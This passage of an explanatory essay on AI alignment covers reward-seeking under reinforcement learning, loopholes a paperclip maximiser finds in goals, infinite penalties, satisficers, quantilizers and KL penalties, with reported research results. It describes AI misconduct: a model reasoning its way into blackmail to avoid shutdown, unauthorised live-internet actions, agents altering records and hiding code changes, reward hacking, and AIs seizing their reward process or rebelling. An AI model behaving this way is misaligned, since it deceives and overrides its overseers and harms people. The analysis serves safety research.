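The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the forum writer vigji, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always make a model seek reward, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

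### When training favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, offers a simplified mathematical model of when training might make an AI seek reward. It calls an attempt at a task reward-seeking if the AI reasons about what the grader wants. If reward-seeking attempts score higher on average than other attempts, training makes them more common. Meanwhile, the AI also gets better at each task without reasoning about the grader, and once it does just as well that way, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage.

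A simplified model with invented numbers shows how reward-seeking can spread before ordinary skill catches up. While reward-seeking earns an extra reward *g*, an amount of training *t* multiplies its odds by e^(*g* × *t*). Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, *g* is 0.2, and ordinary skill catches up after 10 units of training. The odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so about 7% of attempts end up reward-seeking.

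Suppose the developers divide the training among ten kinds of task. Each kind gets a tenth of the practice, so ordinary skill takes 100 units of training to catch up. If the habit of thinking about the grader transfers fully between kinds of task, its odds grow by a factor of e²⁰, and nearly every attempt becomes reward-seeking. If the habit doesn't transfer at all, the share of reward-seeking attempts stays at 7%. More varied training therefore favours reward-seeking only if the habit is general and continues to help.

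The post acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that learning a task by ordinary means doesn't also improve reward-seeking attempts. One commenter added that motives tied to a particular kind of task might be easier to learn because they draw attention to the strategies that work for that kind of task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes this further with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. This matters because varying the training is also a natural way to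 make an AI more generally capable.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning about means, and that a family of related motives is plausible for the same reasons. So even if training does select for a general motive, it may be hard to predict which one.

### Which kind of utility function present models have

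A utility function fitted to a large language model predicts the model's choices between clearly different outcomes, but it predicts little about how hard the model works or what it will do when the stakes are higher.

Nobody has shown that a language model contains a coded utility function. The nearest thing so far is a model's internal representation of its grader. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found such a representation in Claude Fable 5, and that steering the model away from it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is better evidence than finding a ranking of outcomes with a probe, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But the model could use the representation as one influence among many, without scoring every plan by it.

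Present models don't have a utility function in the third sense, one about the world. Training does seem to supply other parts of a maximiser, since finishing a 27-hour task takes a fair amount of planning and some ability to predict the results of actions. In some runs, training also moves models towards something like a coded utility function, but one that scores the grader's verdict. If a convincing false record of paperclips can get the same verdict as real paperclips, a model that seeks only reward has no reason to prefer the real ones.

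A reward-seeking machine could still endanger people. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, it may try to seize control of the process that rewards it. Keeping that control could require computers, energy and protection from anyone who might intervene, so the argument about resources would apply here too.

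## Adding people to what the machine values

In the valley, the machine takes the energy that keeps people alive because its utility function gives their survival too little weight. The obvious remedy is to add a term that rewards human survival so heavily that the machine never gains by killing people. If the builders do this, and even manage to tie the term to real people and not just to camera images of them, the machine has a reason to keep people alive, in whatever sense the term defines "alive".

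### The cheapest way to meet the wording

The factory has 10 units of energy, the valley has 50, and each unit makes one paperclip. The builders add a bonus of 100 to the machine's score if everyone in the valley survives. The earlier example assumed that survival takes 20 units, but suppose people need that much only if they live in their own homes. A planner that searches for an option that uses less energy may find that it can keep them alive but unconscious in a sealed ward for 4 units. The machine then makes 56 paperclips and scores 56 + 100 = 156, whereas leaving the valley alone scores 10 + 100 = 110.

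A bigger bonus makes no difference. If the bonus is W, the ward beats the untouched valley by

(56 + W) − (10 + W) = 46

because the machine collects W either way.

Suppose the builders spot the ward in a simulation and add a clause requiring people to be awake. The machine switches to whichever arrangement uses the fewest resources among those still allowed, and it does the same after each new clause. The resource figures in the table are invented.

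| What earns the bonus | Cheapest arrangement that qualifies | Units spent on people | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alive | Unconscious in a sealed ward | 4 | 56 |
| Alive and awake | Awake in locked cells | 7 | 53 |
| Alive, awake and free to leave | Open cells in the middle of a desert | 8 | 52 |
| All of that, and content when asked | The same cells, with a drug in the food | 9 | 51 |
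| What the builders had in mind | The valley as it is | 50 | 10 |

If an arrangement that people would find unacceptable satisfies the clauses and interferes less with the machine's other goals, the machine will choose it over an acceptable one. A decent life takes land, energy and some freedom to get in the machine's way, so a great many unacceptable arrangements would interfere less. The builders have to exclude all of them, because the machine needs to find only one that they missed.

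*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the same point with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner wants it to get their mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

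According to Yudkowsky, people reject blowing up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die and they want her to live, not because they have a stored rule against it. Adding a ban on explosions to the device copies one result of that judgement but not the judgement itself. He compares this to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. Asking for the mother to be alive would be better, but it would still leave out her health, her state of mind and what happens to the family dog. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

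Yudkowsky thinks no short formula will reproduce human values, because they are numerous and people did not derive them from one another. Some people still hope for such a formula. His *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) describes someone who wants a superintelligence to maximise complexity, and who argues that it would encourage mothers to love their children because that relationship is complex. But a machine that really searched for complexity would also look for anything more complex than that relationship. Leaving out even one human value could be disastrous. For example, a machine that gave people everything they want except control over their own lives would create a familiar kind of dystopia.

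A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* thought the machine would not need "an entire human morality". If someone wishes for ice cream, the machine must consider anything they care about more, such as staying slim, but can ignore whatever matters less to them. This shortens the list of values for a small wish, but it works less well for a machine that can rearrange a whole valley. Such a machine could destroy all the lesser things at once, and together they may matter far more than the wish.

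### Prohibitions and infinite weights

Builders might prefer to forbid harm outright, but in a machine that maximises expected utility, they have to express the prohibition as a penalty, either finite or infinite.

Take a finite penalty of L paperclips for each death, and a plan that gains G paperclips but has a probability *p* of killing one person. The machine goes ahead if

G > *p* × L

If L is a trillion, the machine will accept a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone for anything over a million paperclips. Killing all eight billion people would carry a penalty of 8 × 10²¹ paperclips. The sunlight that falls on the Earth in about 29 years could supply the energy to make that many, so a machine that has a Dyson sphere and plans decades ahead would accept the penalty and close the gap that lets sunlight through.

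A penalty set at a large enough share of everything the machine could ever get would avoid this problem, but it would still apply only to the specified event. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device almost certainly resets any future in which the owner presses it. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them, and this future avoids the penalty because the button was never pressed.

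If the penalty for killing someone is infinite, any action that has any chance of killing someone has an expected utility of minus infinity. Ordering a roll of wire scores minus infinity if there is even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that the delivery lorry kills a pedestrian. Doing nothing gets the same score, because the factory might catch fire and kill someone while the machine is idle. If every option scores minus infinity, the machine has no basis for preferring an order of wire to setting fire to the valley.

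The continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out such penalties. The person who crosses a road for a $10 note satisfies this axiom by accepting a small chance of death for a gain. An agent that would refuse any chance of a death, however small the chance or large the gain, violates the axiom, and no utility function that assigns an ordinary number to each outcome can represent its preferences.

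The builders could use two scores instead. The machine would first compare each option's chance of causing a death and would count paperclips only to break ties. Suppose one plan has a 0.000001000 chance of killing someone and makes a trillion paperclips, and another has a 0.000000999 chance and makes none. The machine would pick the second. Exact ties hardly ever occur, so in practice the machine would only reduce the chance of deaths. That goal is also open-ended, so the machine would still seek resources. If the score covered every death the machine could prevent, it would have a reason to keep people away from stairs, cars and one another, and to stop them having children, because those children would eventually die.

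A more moderate rule would allow any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The planner could get round it by dividing a dangerous plan into small steps. If a plan has a million steps, each with half the permitted risk, the chance of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^1,000,000 ≈ 39%

If the limit instead applies to the machine's whole future, any long enough future exceeds it, even if the machine does nothing. A yearly limit on risk might be sensible for a factory, but it would rely on the machine's own estimates. A planner that maximizes paperclips will tend to pick plans whose dangers its world model underestimates.

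Most people treat "do not kill" as a limit on their own actions, not as a requirement to minimise deaths. Engineers can imitate this by removing certain actions from the planner's list before it scores them, as when a robot arm can't move while somebody is inside its cage. This works when engineers can recognise the forbidden action in advance. Killing is harder to recognise, since the same command to open a valve may water a field one day and flood a house another. Engineers then have to define killing, and the planner will choose the highest-scoring plan that falls just outside their definition.

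### A machine that maximises wellbeing

In all these designs, the machine's goal is to make paperclips, and keeping people alive uses resources that could go toward that goal. Builders might do better to make wellbeing the only goal, so that nothing competes with it. But in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this could also be fatal for humans. The essay is about total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing across all sentient beings, whatever their species. If AIs can feel, and can get more pleasure than humans from each watt of power, the total may be greatest when AIs get all the power. Philosophers call a being with such an advantage a utility monster.

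Suppose each of the 60 units of energy in the factory and the valley produces 1 unit of wellbeing if it goes to people and 1,000 if it goes to AIs. If people get *x* units, total wellbeing is

*x* + 1,000 × (60 − *x*)

Each unit that goes to people lowers the total by 999, so the best value of *x* is 0. People might keep something if a single AI got less and less out of each extra unit, but the machine could create another AI whenever that happened.

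The argument depends on AIs being able to feel, and the essay acknowledges that there is no conclusive proof they can. It also discusses a compromise from Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman, in which AIs with a great capacity for wellbeing get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The humans' share would still be large, since 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times what the Earth receives. Hendrycks objects that the split still shows whom utilitarians would choose if they had to. A simpler objection is that a machine coded to maximise total wellbeing would not reserve even 0.01% for people, because doing so would lower the total by just under 0.01%. The builders would have to write the humans' share into the utility function separately.

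Hendrycks is mainly worried about the people who build AI. He fears that utilitarians at AI companies would risk human extinction for the chance of an enormous population of blissful AIs. The essay cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, whose guess, not based on a survey, is that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior.

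Several readers defended utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum thread about the essay. One pointed out that a superintelligence with the wrong goal wouldn't maximise anybody's wellbeing, so utilitarians have as much reason as anyone to solve the alignment problem. Another said that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AIs may feel nothing or may mostly suffer. The same reader complained that Hendrycks treats a disagreeable conclusion as a refutation, and added that slave owners would have found impartiality disagreeable too. These are reasonable defences of utilitarians, who have to act without knowing whether AIs can feel. But they don't make a wellbeing maximiser safe for people, since a machine convinced that AIs produce more wellbeing per watt than people would still favour AIs to raise the total.

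Hendrycks recommends aligning AIs with common-sense morality and offers his own theory, Eigenism, as a formal version of it. Eigenism weights each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the agent. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, criticises the theory for dividing concern among copies, which implies that the death of everyone on Earth would not be bad if a copy of the Earth existed elsewhere. The theory could also favour replacing people with others who resemble the agent more closely, even if they were less happy. A maximiser could exploit both results. If the agent is an AI, the beings most closely connected to it may be other AIs, so the builders would have to define connection differently.

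### Whether understanding is enough

A natural objection is that a machine intelligent enough to run a valley would know that "keep people alive" doesn't mean keeping a ward full of unconscious bodies, and that a machine that didn't know this wouldn't be capable enough to be dangerous. Language models have made this objection more persuasive, because they usually interpret ordinary requests the way people mean them.

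But an explicit maximiser keeps its knowledge of what people mean in its world model and chooses by its utility function. Even if the machine is certain that the ward will horrify its builders, the scores will still be 156 and 110. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for readers who took it as a claim that machines would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the essay is about how much a builder has to get a machine to want.

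A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* suggested giving the machine the final goal of interpreting its instructions correctly. Such a machine would look for ambiguities in its instructions and ask about them, so nobody would have to supply a complete morality beforehand. Another commenter replied that an AI can understand a moral rule without being motivated to follow it. The suggestion would work if builders could install that goal, but "do what we mean" is no easier to write as code than "keep people alive". Builders also can't leave the job to the finished machine, because it will be motivated to correct its goal only if it is already motivated to do what they meant.

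Language models have changed this problem because their first stage of training gives them a good grasp of what people mean before developers train them to pursue anything. Developers can therefore try to use a concept the network already has instead of defining it. This approach improves on what Yudkowsky imagined in 2007 and makes crude misreadings much less likely. But it works only if the concept also controls what the model does, which isn't always the case.

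In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI in a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning before it blackmails him. The model recognises that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but goes ahead because its main directive is to serve American interests.

Models have also misbehaved outside fiction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. Anthropic attributes the incident partly to motivated reasoning, or finding arguments for a conclusion one already favours. Such reasoning can lead a model to break a rule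 it understands.

### Training a character from written principles

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates an AI's options from its motivations. Monitoring and other restrictions limit an AI's options, while its motivations determine how it evaluates the options it has. Carlsmith's main worry rests on the premises that superintelligent AIs might become able to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to do it. He urges people to judge these premises separately. Someone who doubts that AIs will ever be so powerful can still agree that, if they were, everyone's safety would depend on their not choosing to take over.

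Developers can't test that choice directly, because an AI that failed the test would already have taken control. They have to give the AI good motivations in situations where it can do little damage, and hope the motivations carry over to situations where it could take control. Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution.

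The constitution is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why, and the company published an 84-page version in January 2026. Anthropic uses it in training without turning it into a formula. A language model does not compare every possible arrangement of a valley with the constitution's wording, so searching for the easiest loophole is less of a problem than in an explicit maximiser. Some risk remains because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that exploits a gap in the scoring. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating.

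The researchers tested several ways of training on principles, mostly with older Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time in three fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. After they trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. This largely fits Yudkowsky's story, since a refusal without reasons is like a ban on explosions.

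In one set of training conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, for instance to someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The most important step in preparing the conversations was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

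Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think earlier models had too little safety training for work as agents, so the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

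In the same experiments, training on close copies of the test improved the scores but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have overestimated the model's safety. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee its behaviour elsewhere. In a follow-up, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding code changes in new simulated workplaces. The company also attributed the unauthorised actions of 2026 partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which is a small-scale version of the paperclip maximiser's fault.

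Researchers at the company are cautious about relying on this training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some training carried over to very different situations and some did not. Developers still have to find out whether their training carries over, and they can check only the situations they think to test.

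Reading a model's explanations may not be enough to tell whether it values people. The ethical reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' training examples was the explanation the assistant gave the user, and a model can learn to give good explanations without acting on them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so his team is working on ways to examine a model's internal activity directly.

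## Limiting how much the machine wants and how hard it searches

Builders who can't be sure a machine values people properly might accept that its goal is flawed and limit how far the machine pursues it. They could give it a goal it can finish, or stop its planner from reaching the most extreme plans. Neither approach requires a full account of what people value.

### Exactly one million paperclips

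Suppose the utility function gives 1 if the machine has made exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Bostrom pointed out that a maximiser would keep working after it had made the million, because it can never be certain of its count. Its sensors may be faulty, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false.

If the machine assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the count being wrong, its expected utility is 1 − 10⁻⁶. Checks that cut this probability to one in a billion would raise its expected utility to 1 − 10⁻⁹. The gain is only 0.000000999, but nothing else is left to gain, and a maximiser prefers any gain to none. It could build better sensors, more computers to look for mistakes in its reasoning, and defences against anyone who might take a paperclip away. Capping the number of paperclips therefore doesn't limit the resources that the machine uses to make sure it has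 them.

A cost on resources does stop it. Suppose each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, and the builders subtract an amount *c* for the resources that each check uses. After *n* checks, the expected utility is

EU(*n*) = 1 − 10⁻ⁿ − *c* × *n*

Check number *n* adds 9 × 10⁻ⁿ, so it is worth doing only if that is more than *c*. With *c* at 10⁻⁸, the eighth check adds 9 × 10⁻⁸ and the ninth only 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the machine stops after eight. With *c* a thousand times higher, it stops after five. The builders therefore don't need to set *c* very precisely, but it has to cover every resource that people would miss. If it covers electricity but not land, the machine will favour checks that use land. Penalising resource use is a simple way of penalising effects in the world. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a study guide to Bostrom's book, suggests researching how to ask for ten paperclips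 without the machine devoting the universe to slightly better odds of success.

Caps on utility do solve the problem of Pascal's mugging outright. In this thought experiment, a stranger promises a maximiser with unbounded utility a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it outweighs everything else, so the maximiser hands over its wallet.

### An AI that people could pay

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a softer cap. Forethought, a research organisation, wants developers to train AIs so that each extra dollar's worth of resources matters less to them than the one before. Its example of a utility function for wealth of *w* dollars is

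u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This gives 0.63 for $100 and 0.86 for $200, and it never exceeds 1. Suppose an AI with a goal that nobody intended thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. Rebellion is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Cooperation for a payment of *x* is worth 0.51 × u(*x*), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches about $394. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would demand at least half of everything it could seize.

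The proposal shares a weakness with the million paperclips. Near the cap, more resources add almost nothing, so only the probability of getting them matters. If the AI thinks rebellion has a 52% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise, no payment is large enough, because even the maximum utility of 1 gives the promise an expected utility of only 0.51. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be too confident of success to be paid off, and hopes to make deals with less powerful ones first. An AI that is too averse to risk would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take a 51% chance of a much larger payment. A wide range of attitudes between these extremes would work, which matters because developers can't train an AI to follow an exact formula.

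### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for setting a standard and accepting any option that meets it. Someone selling a house might take the first offer above £300,000 instead of waiting for the highest. A machine whose standard is nine expected paperclips could stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and it would have no reason to keep recounting them.

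*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, objects that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code can also meet its standard by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser expects to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position, so if the satisficer has a plan that meets the standard, becoming a maximiser meets it too. Rewriting its code may be easier than following the original plan if that plan is complicated.

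This argument shows that a satisficer has no reason not to become a maximiser, which is less than the post's title claims. A machine that can meet its standard either way is indifferent, and the satisficing rule doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes. But a commenter found a case in which the rewrite is the only acceptable option. A satisficer that needs nine paperclips enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down it gets 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so its prospects are

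0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

which isn't enough. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and so expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. The satisficer therefore rewrites itself before the coin toss. A machine that chose a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to, but it would play the game exactly as a maximiser does.

Other readers thought the problem was where Armstrong had applied the standard. His machine applies it to the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, for which the expected number is 10. If the utility function itself is capped, so that paperclips after the ninth add nothing, the same gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the machine rejects it. Such a machine also gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that it is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and most of the remaining disagreement was about words.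 But a machine with a capped utility function will keep checking its count, while one with a standard for its expected score can stop once it meets the standard, though what it does to meet it may be terrible.

Adding a rule that the expected score must never again fall below the standard doesn't help. Armstrong noted that the machine could then blind itself or switch itself off, so that it never received evidence that would lower the expected score. Even a satisficer that leaves its own code alone might build a separate machine to gather resources, and that machine could keep working long after the satisficer had met its standard.

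### A short horizon

Builders could also limit how far ahead the machine looks. Say it makes 100 paperclips a day and could spend 30 days building a power station, during which it would make none, and then make 1,000 a day. If its utility function counts only the paperclips it makes in the next *H* days, the power station is worthwhile when

1,000 × (*H* − 30) > 100 × *H*

that is, when *H* is more than about 33. A machine that counts a single week's paperclips will not build it. Nor will it spend years gaining influence over a government, and it gains nothing by preventing people from switching it off after the week is over.

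A machine that counts only the next week will still do anything that raises its utility within that week. If it can take a nearby hospital's generator in an afternoon, the short horizon won't stop it. It also ignores later harm, so it would store its waste in barrels that start to leak on the eighth day. A short horizon can even remove a reason to spare people, because sparing them can cause a delay that is negligible over a long horizon but a serious loss over a short one.

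The horizon also has to shrink as the machine becomes more capable, since it can do more in a week. People lose its help with any project that takes longer than a week, unless they divide the work into week-long pieces and judge for themselves what each piece contributes.

### Taylor's quantilizer

These limits change what the machine wants or when it stops looking, but they still let it choose any plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that also takes into account how unusual a plan is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximiser.

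The builders of a quantilizer first choose a base distribution over actions, such as how often a trusted person would take each one. The machine ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With *q* = 1, it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over everything the person might conceivably do.

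The table shows a quantilizer running the paperclip factory with *q* = 0.01. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Chance that a trusted manager does it | Paperclips | Chance that the quantilizer does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the wire from hospital equipment | 0.0001% | 60 | 0.01% |
| Find cheaper wire and run an extra shift | 9.9999% | 18 | 99.99% |
| Run an extra shift | 30% | 14 | 0% |
| Run the usual shift | 60% | 10 | 0% |

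A maximiser would strip the hospital. The quantilizer also ranks that action highest, but stripping the hospital makes up only a ten-thousandth of the top 1% it keeps, so it nearly always finds cheaper wire instead. It makes 18 paperclips on average, compared with the manager's 12.

The guarantee follows from one property of the procedure. Let P(*a*) be the chance of action *a* in the base distribution and Q(*a*) its chance under the quantilizer. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the probability and scaling it back up to 100% multiplies a chance by 1/*q* at most, so

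Q(*a*) ≤ P(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ P(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The expected harm from the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the base distribution. If stripping the hospital is the only harmful action, the manager's risk is one in a million and the quantilizer's is one in 10,000, exactly 100 times as high. This limit holds even if the builders don't know which actions are harmful and never mentioned hospitals in the utility function. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely safe.

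Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a strategy took some action *a* with probability greater than P(*a*)/*q*, that action might be the only harmful one, and the guarantee would fail. A safe strategy must therefore keep every action within this limit. The best such strategy takes the highest-ranked actions as often as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

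The design also partly answers Armstrong's objection that building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice. If a trusted person would almost never build a maximiser, a quantilizer will seldom build one. *Embedded Agency* cautions that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers when it improves itself or builds new agents. Only the base distribution protects against this, and that protection would be weak if the trusted people were programmers who wrote and launched AI agents every day.

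### Ten thousand decisions

The bound applies to a single decision. If the factory's quantilizer makes 10,000 separate decisions with the same options, about a week's work at one a minute, the chance that it strips a hospital at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The manager's risk over the same number of decisions is about 1%.

Limiting each choice separately works better when the risks are independent. When they aren't, a machine that writes one character at a time could pick characters that are each fairly common in the base distribution and still produce a dangerous program that no trusted person would write. Each choice would stay within its limit, but the limits multiply. If *q* is one half, each character can be up to twice as likely as in the base distribution, so a sequence of 100 characters can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

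The builders can restore the guarantee by having the machine rank whole plans of 10,000 decisions and pick from the top fraction. With *q* = 0.1, the manager's 1% risk over the whole plan then becomes at most 10%. But a manager's good and bad decisions mostly average out over a long plan, so the best tenth of plans are barely better than the rest. If the decisions are independent, this quantilizer makes about 120,500 paperclips, compared with 120,000 for the manager and 180,000 for the quantilizer that chose each decision separately.

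The bound can also be useless when ordinary actions have large hidden effects. Suppose half of the manager's actions do 1,000 units of unnoticed good and the other half do 1,000 units of unnoticed harm. These effects cancel out on average, but the highest-scoring actions might all come from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on a limit to how much good the utility function leaves out. If the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the trusted person has a guarantee.

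Picking at random does little for safety by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers quantilizers whose base distribution makes every outcome equally likely. The machine that could be switched off or stay on has four possible end states, one where it is off and three where it is on. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best two of the four stays on at least half the time whatever its goal is, and always stays on for half of the possible goals. A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and a uniform one is unsafe because it treats stripping a hospital as being as normal as running the usual shift.

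### Tests in games, language models and robots

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a score that left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line on a hill but was scored on how far to the right it was. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forwards but was scored on how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which players can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to forbid. Maximisers exploited all three scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forwards and fell over.

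The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, and all of them did better than the maximisers by the designer's real standard. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat an imitator at the hopping task, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators. Carey's guarantee applied only to pinball, one of those two games, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

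For a language model, a natural base distribution is the model's output after it has learned to predict human text, before any further training. In a method called best-of-N, the model writes N answers and developers keep the one that a reward model scores highest. This approximates quantilizing with *q* = 1/N. The chance of getting any given answer is at most N times its chance in a single attempt, so the same bound holds, with N in place of 1/*q*.

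Raising N, the number of options the machine chooses among, makes the machine search harder and weakens the protection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem on the inevitability of reward hacking, which here means raising a score at the expense of the quality it is supposed to measure, and analyses a threshold for it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar problem in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured movements whose scores were too optimistic. The researchers then fixed N at 75 and, instead of always taking the top-scoring movement, chose at random with better odds for higher scores. They ran 60 cases ten times each. They call the benefit modest, and no single degree of randomness was best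 both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error.

Best-of-N only approximates a quantilizer, and it takes a lot of computation when *q* is tiny, because the system has to generate and score a huge number of candidates for each decision. In a reply to a reader of its newsletter, Forethought wrote that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### The divergence penalty

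Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly use a related safeguard. They subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the base model, the version of the model that they started with. Training then aims for the policy π that maximises

E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the reward, π₀ is the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

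KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) × log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

For each possible answer *y*, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give it than the base model, and then averages over the answers that the trained model gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this penalty:

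π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β)

The reward multiplies the base model's probabilities instead of replacing them. Suppose the base model flatters the user in 1% of its answers, and flattery earns a reward of 1 while honest answers earn 0. With β at 1, the best policy flatters 2.7% of the time. The share rises to 60% with β at 0.2 and to 99.6% with β at 0.1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the same formula follows from treating the base model as a set of prior beliefs and the reward as evidence.

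If the base model can never give an answer, a policy with finite divergence from it can't either. For answers that are possible but rare, a limit on divergence is a much looser safeguard than a quantilizer, which limits how much the probability of each action can increase. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 diverges from its base by at most log(100), about 4.6 nats, and takes an action that is one-in-a-million under the base with probability at most 1 in 10,000. A policy limited only to a total divergence of 4.6 nats can take that action 38% of the time.

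### Rewards with extreme errors

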